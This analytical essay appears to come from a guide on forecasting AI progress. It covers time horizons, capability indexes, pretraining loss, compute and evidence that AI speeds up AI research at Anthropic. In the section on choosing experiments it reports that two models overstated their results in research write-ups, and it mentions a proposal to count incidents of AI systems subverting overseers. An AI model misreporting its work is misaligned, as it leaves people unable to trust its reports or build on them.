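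Errors in the recorded task times can distort the horizons without changing the trend. If every recorded time is five times too long, every horizon is also five times too long, but the doubling time is correct. The trend is wrong only if the error varies with task length. Suppose one-hour tasks are recorded correctly, but tasks recorded as eight hours really take four. An apparent three doublings would then be only two, and the true doubling time would be 50% longer than the published one. The evidence is weakest for long tasks, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 longest and used estimates for the others.

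In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care taken over the tasks but rejects human time as a measure of their difficulty. One task is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. Its specification is 3,000 words long, and the recorded human time is 23 hours 37 minutes. A task can take a person that long because it requires deep thought or because there are many rules to implement, and the second kind might be much easier for an AI. The results for GPT-5 support Marcus to some extent. Tasks that take similar amounts of human time divide into those the model always solves and those it never does, which would not happen if human time captured difficulty for AI.

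METR's definition of task length prevents short problems from being added together to make a long task. A thousand one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks because people could divide them up, while a long task must be a single piece of work in which later steps depend on earlier ones. The time people need for a task doesn't have to measure difficulty precisely to be useful, as long as models fail more often as it increases. But because the measure is imprecise, the horizon depends on the mix of tasks METR chooses at each length.

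Marcus also objects to the 50% threshold. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, so the choice of threshold affects the length of the time horizon more than its growth. That may hold for METR's tasks but not for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often its agents completed real research tasks, grouped by how long the company estimated a person would need. The last two columns of the table apply METR's type of curve to those figures, using the geometric midpoint of each time range.

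| Month in 2026 | Success, 2 to 4 hours | Success, 4 to 8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

On this calculation the 50% horizon doubled about every five months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. Two points are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, though the last 80% figure is consistent with Naam's adjusted estimate of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Naam emphasises how slowly the 80% horizon grew between June and October, but someone using the same company's 50% figures could describe rapid progress. A forecaster should check both horizons before accepting either description.

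### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids dependence on a single set of tasks by combining dozens of benchmarks. The method comes from "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks", which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who have sat different exams, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it puts models and benchmarks on the same scale even when most models have taken only some of the tests. A standard form of the model is:

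expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the logistic curve behind the logit scale. *C* is again a model's ability, *D* is now the difficulty of a whole benchmark, and *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the scores.

In an invented example, model A scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one. Model B was tested only on the hard one and scores 50%. Let *a* be 1 for both benchmarks, and set the easy benchmark's difficulty at 0, since only differences matter.

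| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of A, from the easy benchmark | 0 + logit(0.88) | 2 |
| Difficulty of the hard benchmark, from A's score | 2 − logit(0.12) | 4 |
| Ability of B, from the hard benchmark | 4 + logit(0.50) | 4 |
| Predicted score of B on the easy benchmark | 1 / (1 + e^(−4)) | 98% |

Model B would have saturated the easy benchmark, but we can still say it is two units better than Model A. When the hard benchmark saturates, a third can replace it, as long as some models have taken both the hard benchmark and the third. The published index uses a stretched version of this scale, on which good models in 2025 scored around 150.

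The links between benchmarks are also the weak point. If developers train heavily for a new benchmark, their models look more able and the benchmark looks easier, and the error spreads to other estimates. Results also depend on which benchmarks are included. Anthropic keeps its own version of Epoch AI's index, called the AECI. In spring 2026 the AECI showed Claude Mythos Preview making about six months of progress in two months, while outside estimates of the model's score on Epoch AI's index were close to the trend. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks. A reader replied that the outside estimates were conversions of Anthropic's own figures, so the two indexes had not independently disagreed. Todd also heard that Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made its numbers slightly too high.

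A model can also score high on the index and still perform poorly at work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in late 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none of the six met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The index has this gap between tests and work because the benchmarks in it do.

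### Whether the index sped up

There is good evidence that AI progress accelerated in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the change in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch AI also finds that since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

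By Naam's rule of thumb, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At fourteen points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, or 130 days, almost exactly METR's rate since 2023. The agreement is reassuring, but it isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely mainly on tasks that a computer can grade, and companies have been training their models on that kind of task.

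Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures and found no speedup in the one it built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, has not focused on such conditions. If so, the 2024 acceleration was partly specific to the situations companies trained for, which would favour the gap hypothesis over the fast hypothesis.

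The evidence for a second acceleration is harder to interpret. In late 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* pointed out that the industry's speedup in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's best scores stayed on their old trend until late 2025, then began rising about twice as fast. (According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates Anthropic's speedup at 1.9 times.) Each company had doubled its pace once, so it would be wrong to multiply the two speedups and conclude that the industry was moving four times as fast as in 2023. nostalgebraist suggests that the later speedup could be the same change, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, reaching Anthropic a year late.

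If Anthropic was catching up with a technique that its competitor already had, its scores should settle into a steady new trend. If AI research tools are truly accelerating the work, the slope should keep getting steeper and other companies should show a second speedup as well. A few more quarters of data for each company would distinguish these explanations better than more argument about the industry's best score.

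### Pretraining loss

A language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, teaches it to predict the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge collection of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text that developers have held back:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln( probability the model gave to the token that came next )

A model's loss on a text of *N* tokens is the average of −ln *p* over those tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If a model gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61)/3, or about 0.80. Researchers also call this log-perplexity. Nobody has to write test questions or decide what counts as a correct answer, and the loss reaches zero only if the model predicts every token with certainty.

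Companies used to guard these figures closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published them for its models since GPT-3.5, using code from the company's own software as the held-out text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began getting groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token had risen from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with this model. OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

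Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures, leaving out an unreleased internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to OpenAI's window would take five or six months at the newer rate and roughly three years at the older one.

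But the older rate is an average over a period that included a long stall. Zvi notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Before the stall, loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, or at least 0.064 a year. The 2026 rate is at most two and a half times that.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a mundane explanation for what followed. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used computing power that it had not been able to exploit before. A rough check favours gw. From February to November 2026 the fitted line fell by about 0.12. Adding the slow decline of the previous two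 years and averaging over the whole period gives about 0.06 a year, no faster than the minimum rate between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

OpenAI similarly attributes most of the steep fall to long-term investments in research and computing power and a smaller part to automation, though it adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw's account is therefore a good starting assumption. If it is right, the decline will slow once the backlog runs out. If loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027, catching up will no longer be a plausible explanation.

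### What loss leaves out

The most serious objection is that loss does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But later reinforcement learning can make the model far more capable without changing the loss. The figures in the table are Kaplan's, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

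| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, yet it scores well below o1 and o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly identical loss. Someone who had only the loss figures would have concluded that AI barely improved between 2023 and late 2025.

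Comparisons between models also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokenizer it adopted with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer split some code into 1,000 tokens and the new one splits it into 950. A loss of 0.91 per token totals 910 with the old tokenizer, and a loss of 0.904 per token totals 859 with the new one. The total falls by almost 6%, although the loss per token falls by less than 1%. This effect could explain part of the apparent stall after GPT-4.

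Microsoft managed a fair comparison by using both OpenAI's tokenizer and its held-out text. Its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. For companies with different tokenizers, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the original text:

bits per byte = (loss × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

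This solves the tokenizer problem, but companies would still have to agree on a collection of text that none of them had trained on, and then keep it secret enough to stay useful. OpenAI's codebase also covers only code, which OpenAI itself considers a poor way to judge GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models had trained on.

Another worry is that the held-out text is small, as OpenAI admits. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement, but Zvi doubts it. All the models predicted the same text, so an unusually hard or easy passage would affect them all, and chance alone seems unlikely to explain a fall from above 0.9 to 0.76. A small sample could still exaggerate the fall if newer models had trained on more code in that style.

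Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so this floor must be above zero. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 removed about half of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but only a quarter if it is 0.30. OpenAI expects progress to look slower near the floor even though each small gain will mean more. A flattening curve could therefore mean either that pretraining had stalled or that loss was close to the floor, and a forecaster would need another measure to tell which.

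### Training compute

Before companies disclosed any losses, outsiders often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a substitute. Its appeal for forecasting is that companies have to order chips and build data centres long before they can train on them. The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

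Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Companies rarely disclose either quantity, so outsiders infer them from prices, speed and hardware. Todd, for example, used Claude Mythos Preview's higher price to estimate its size.

In December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, some with far fewer. Public estimates had typically been too high. Some of these models were among the most capable available, and Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish agrees in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, and adds that progress could accelerate without much larger training runs if AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

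Counts of raw training operations can quickly become misleading as algorithms improve. If algorithms become five times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2026 would match one that needed 2.5 × 10^27 in 2024. A chart of raw operations would not show that 25-fold gain. California's law on frontier AI has the same problem because it uses 10^26 operations as a threshold. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June 2026 because the higher figure misses some very capable models.

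Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. That makes the industry's total supply of compute a better signal than the size of any one training run, and outsiders can see it more easily. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled from the second to the third quarter of 2026, reaching the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100 chips. Those chips will affect models only after companies install them and run experiments, so shipments give early warning of added capacity but don't show how companies will use it.

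### Which measure would move first

The order depends on where the improvement comes from.

| Source of the improvement | Pretraining loss | ECI | 50% and 80% time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pretraining | Falls first, before release | Rises when testers score the finished model | Rise later, if the gain carries over to long tasks |
| Better reinforcement learning for clear-cut problems | No change | Probably rises first | Rise if the skills help with software tasks |
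| Better planning and error correction over long tasks | Little or no change | Rises only if its benchmarks include such tasks | Probably rise first |
| Greater reliability on short tasks | Little or no change | May rise slightly | The 80% horizon rises more than the 50% |

Loss gives the earliest signal in principle, because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends. Anthropic's published curve includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and also scored well above Claude Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's index. Outsiders who had seen only released models would not have known about either gain.

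In practice, the lead depends on when companies publish their data. Cotra and Denain found a break in OpenAI's data at February 2026, but OpenAI didn't publish the data until late November. By then the new models' benchmark results were already public, so outsiders got the leading indicator last. If companies published losses every quarter, including those of unreleased models, outsiders would see the losses first. ECI would usually come next, since it can be estimated from a handful of benchmark results, and time horizons would follow once METR had run and checked its tests.

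A forecaster would have needed both the loss curve and METR's time horizon to confirm the two recent accelerations. In 2024 the loss of OpenAI's models stayed almost flat while reasoning made them much better at benchmarks and long tasks, so the loss curve alone would not have shown the first acceleration. In 2026 the loss fell steeply, but METR's existing tasks became too short to measure the best models, which left the time horizon with error bars too wide to confirm the second.

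## Signs that AI is speeding up AI research

Benchmarks, time horizons and pretraining loss measure how capable AI systems have become. Few of these or other signals could move a forecast as far as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because a speedup changes the rate of progress. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the current pace. A new model that is six months ahead of the trend brings the milestone six months closer. If AI doubles the pace of research, the wait falls to two years, and if the pace then keeps doubling every year, the wait falls to about 15 months.

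### Why outsiders see so little of it

Public scores can look ordinary while a company uses a better model for its own research, which is why Cotra wants companies to publish their internal scores. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who saw only the released models could have argued that Anthropic had made one jump with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that argument untenable. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system develops its own successor.)

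The companies have trouble measuring the effect too, because they can't compare their progress with that of an identical company doing the same research without AI. It also helps to distinguish three quantities. The automation share is how much of the research work AI does, uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, and acceleration is how much faster the models improve as a result. A company could automate half its tasks and gain little uplift if those tasks took little time anyway. It could also have a large uplift but little acceleration if its researchers spend most of the day waiting for experiments to finish.

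*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on AI progress and human oversight. One is the capital share of research spending, the proportion that goes to computing rather than staff. Another is how researchers divide their time. If they stop writing code and spend their days reviewing it, review has probably become the bottleneck. The paper also proposes counting incidents in which AI systems subvert the people overseeing them, since faster research is more dangerous if supervision can't keep up.

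The capital share is the easiest of these metrics to misread, because it also rises when a company buys more chips. Time allocation is closer to what a forecaster needs, though only the companies can collect it. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies and independent organisations start tracking such metrics, with support from governments.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access to one company. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

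Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Before the assessment, there were good reasons to expect a smaller speedup. Research tends to have diminishing returns, and progress has depended on growing compute, so an overall acceleration would probably require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

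The main public measurement compares how fast Anthropic's models improved before and after October 2025 on the AECI, the company's version of Epoch AI's index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This ratio depends as much on the earlier rate as on the later one. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year before the break and 28.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If the early models had really been improving by 20 points a year, the ratio would be 1.4. METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as nostalgebraist's explanation would imply.

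Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The confidence interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the choice of analysis, so a forecaster should use METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3.

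Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An increase when newer models are included is consistent with continuing acceleration, but this difference is too small to show it.

METR is much less certain how much of this is due to AI. It guesses about 80%, and believes that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative, was not the cause. More staff, more computing power for experiments, or better ideas could still explain part of the increase. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI was mostly helping them rather than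 making fully autonomous contributions, though they saw signs that this would soon change.

METR also looked for bottlenecks and found no evidence that algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would significantly limit progress over the next 12 months. But its view changed several times as more detailed information arrived, and it isn't confident in its current one. Suppose METR had a 50% chance of missing a serious bottleneck if there was one, and a 95% chance of reporting none if there was none. The likelihood ratio is then 1.9, and a forecaster who gave a bottleneck a 50% probability should lower it to 34%. These figures are illustrative, but a search that could easily have missed a bottleneck justifies an update of roughly that size.

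### How much a reader can check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which depended on the redacted material. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore examine the trend in the index, but they have to trust METR's judgement on the 80% and the bottlenecks, which METR says is more reliance than it would like. The full evidence might not have settled the matter either, since METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both very unsure how to combine it.

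Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that revealing exactly what drives the speedup would show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the other reason given was commercial sensitivity, and outsiders can't tell which redactions were made for which reason.

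METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During the process, Anthropic offered a job to one member of the team. That person declined, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed their work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

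The best sign of METR's independence is that it contradicted Anthropic on an awkward point. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public wording was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3.

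METR concluded that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic erred here by understating the acceleration, so outsiders can't correct its statements by discounting them for the exaggeration people usually suspect from AI companies.

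### Randomised trials of uplift

A 2025 METR experiment seems to be evidence against a speedup. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, on well-known open-source projects to which they regularly contributed. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools available between February and June 2025. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

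The developers' measured uplift was 0.84 (1/1.19), but they perceived an uplift of 1.25 (1/0.8), an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5. Because the study was randomised, it is strong evidence about those developers and tools. But the developers knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute than it would have on unfamiliar code.

METR (2025) then investigated why models with rapidly growing time horizons had been so little help. It gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet tasks from the same kind of project, with the software already installed. The agent had enough context to solve them, because developers on these projects discuss their work in public. It passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its solutions was ready to merge. Developers who use such code have to spend time repairing it, which can cancel out the time they saved by not writing it.

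METR began a second trial with newer tools. It estimated that AI cut task time by 18% (an uplift of 1.22) for developers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals included no effect. METR (2026) explains that the bigger problem was who took part and which tasks they brought. Many developers now expected so much from AI that they didn't want to risk having to work without it. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

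Suppose AI halves the time needed for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the average saving is 25%. But if the developer withholds from the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving will be only 17%. METR thinks it is probably missing the most active AI users altogether, and expects the distortion to grow as the tools improve. This makes trials of this design least reliable when uplift is large.

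### What staff report and how much code they merge

Surveys can include the heavy users whom trials miss, but they rely on people's impressions. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR expects speed to exceed value, and one likely reason is that people use AI for extra tasks they would not otherwise have bothered with. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because knowing about the 2025 trial made them more cautious, or because they had less work that AI could do.

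Anthropic's staff give far higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive in October 2026, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide acceleration. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

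*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, offers a stricter way to ask how much AI speeds up a company's work. It compares the company's present situation with one in which all its technical employees have no AI but can do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. If the company would be indifferent between the two, AI is giving it a fourfold "serial labor acceleration". Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached that level. This comparison is useful because it makes people count the hours in which AI does nothing for them. Someone who finished one coding job in a twelfth of the usual time might answer "12x" in a poll but give a much lower number here.

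If Anthropic's staff overestimated their productivity by as much as the developers in the 2025 trial did, correcting for it would reduce 12x only to about 8x. Either the staff were much worse judges of their own productivity than those developers, or they were answering a different question.

Code output doesn't depend on anyone's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considers the case where the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Coding agents alone would then have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers under every standard economic model Kwa tried, though others at METR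 disagree.

A simple version of such a model treats research output as a product of coding and other work:

uplift = (increase in code)^s

If researchers spend 40% of their working time coding (*s* = 0.4), eight times as much code gives an uplift of 2.3. If the new code is worth only half as much per line, the increase is effectively fourfold and the uplift falls to 1.7. Uplift also falls below 2 if researchers spend less than a third of their time coding. Kwa's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the quality of the code, which Anthropic cautions about.

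### Leading research and choosing experiments

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so it is better evidence that the share is rising than of how large it is. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Todd extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead most of the research by mid-2027. He considers nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

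The 26% automation share is compatible with different amounts of uplift. If it means that AI now does work that used to take 26% of staff hours, and supervision takes no time, people still have to do the other 74%, so the uplift is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. If AI also helps them do that remaining work 1.5 times as fast, the total uplift is 1.5/0.74, or about 2. An automation share doesn't count this second speedup, so it can be low even when uplift is substantial.

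Much of the remaining work is deciding what to investigate. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested part of that skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions, so differences in programming ability didn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

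Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) found much weaker performance when models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence that models can invent one.

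The two tests measure different abilities. Someone can be very good at picking the next experiment on a given problem and still not think of an approach that nobody has tried. Anthropic describes a similar gap in its own work, where Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals.

Epoch AI's comparison was also demanding, because the human method was a known success selected from everything that many researchers had tried. A typical researcher with the same budget might have achieved nothing either. The result is therefore strong evidence against the claim that models can reliably make major discoveries alone, but only weak evidence against the claim that they are as useful as an ordinary researcher. The inflated write-ups matter in both cases, because people have to check the work before they can build on it.

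### How the results can all be true

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. The 2025 trial ended 16 months before METR's assessment did. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, they grew about 13-fold in between. The trial found a slowdown with early-2025 tools, so it is outdated as evidence against a claim about late 2026.

The rest comes mainly from comparing uplift with acceleration. Research needs computing power for experiments as well as people's work, and AI that helps the people doesn't create more chips. A common simplification is:

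acceleration = uplift^a

The exponent *a* is between 0 and 1 and represents how much research progress depends on labour rather than compute. The table shows the acceleration for several values of *a*.

| Uplift | a = 0.25 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 6.4 |

If AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to 1.8 times the old rate, the implied uplift in staff productivity is 3.2x when *a* is 0.5. The 12x from the Slack polls would fit only if *a* were about 0.24, which would mean that progress depended mostly on compute. Nobody outside the companies knows *a*, and it may change as AI finds ways to learn more from each experiment. A forecaster who hears that staff are 12 times as productive shouldn't conclude that progress is 12 times as fast, or that the staff are wrong just because the pace has only doubled.

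Epoch AI's test is compatible with METR's estimate because the pace of research can double without AI inventing anything. People can choose the direction while AI writes the code, runs the experiments and analyses the results. A randomised trial inside an AI company, using its best models, would be a much better test of METR's 80% figure. If it found hardly any uplift, most of the acceleration would need another explanation.

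### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift by assuming that (uplift − 1) doubles at regular intervals. It subtracts 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI is no help at all, so the part that grows is the excess over 1. The time needed to reach a target is:

months = doubling time × log₂[ (target uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1) ]

An uplift of 20 would let people do a year's work in less than three weeks. If uplift goes from 2 to 20, its excess over 1 grows from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months. Starting from an uplift of 1.2, the excess grows from 0.2 to 19, which takes 6.6 doublings, or 33 months.

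| Current uplift | Doublings to reach 20 | 3 months each | 5 months each | 8 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.6 | 20 months | 33 months | 53 months |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 16 | 26 | 42 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 10 | 16 | 26 |

The doubling time matters most, because the wait is proportional to it, while halving the current excess (the uplift above 1) adds only one doubling. The doubling time is also harder to estimate than the current excess. Respondents to a single question in METR's survey put the value uplift from AI at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The first two figures imply a doubling time of 6.9 months, so uplift would take 29 months to rise from 2 to 20. The last two imply a doubling time of 20.5 months and a wait of more than seven years.

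Old estimates matter too, because they determine the doubling time. Suppose uplift rose from 1.2 to 2 in nine months. The gain above 1 then doubles every 3.9 months, and 20x is about 16 months away. If the earlier figure should have been 1.4, the doubling time is 6.8 months and 20x is 29 months away. An error of 0.2 in a nine-month-old survey therefore moves the date by about a year, and people in the 2025 trial made far larger errors.

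The forecast also depends on starting from the right quantity. METR's figure of 2 is an acceleration, which would correspond to an uplift of 4 if *a* is 0.5 and AI caused all of the acceleration. Extrapolating from an uplift of 4 gives 20x in 13 months instead of 21. Someone who took the Slack polls literally would start at 12 and expect 20x in four months.

A steady doubling also assumes that AI can speed up a growing share of the work. As in Newman's example of a half-automated job, the work that AI can't speed up limits the overall uplift. If supervision, checking AI's write-ups and deciding what to try next now take up 10% of researchers' time and AI can't shorten them, uplift will never exceed 10.

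## Revenue, adoption and jobs as signals

Company accounts, surveys of workers and payroll records are easier to check than evidence about AI research, much of which outsiders have to take on trust. They also help show whether people find AI useful enough to pay for it and change how they work, which test scores don't measure. Most of these measures lag AI capability, some by years, and all of them also respond to things other than AI.

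| Series | What it measures | Timing relative to capability | What else moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies' revenue | What customers pay for AI | Follows within months | Prices, advertising, market share |
| Adoption | Share of workers or tasks that use AI | Follows over months or years | Employers' rules, training, habit |
| Job postings | Employers' hiring plans | May move early if employers anticipate AI | Interest rates, the business cycle |
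| Employment | People in work | Usually follows, perhaps by years | The same, and earlier overhiring |
| Productivity and GDP | Output per hour, and in total | Follows by years or decades | Almost everything |
| Interest rates and share prices | Investors' expectations | May move first | Inflation, public borrowing, appetite for risk |

### Revenue

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, or run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. OpenAI calculates its figure by adding revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

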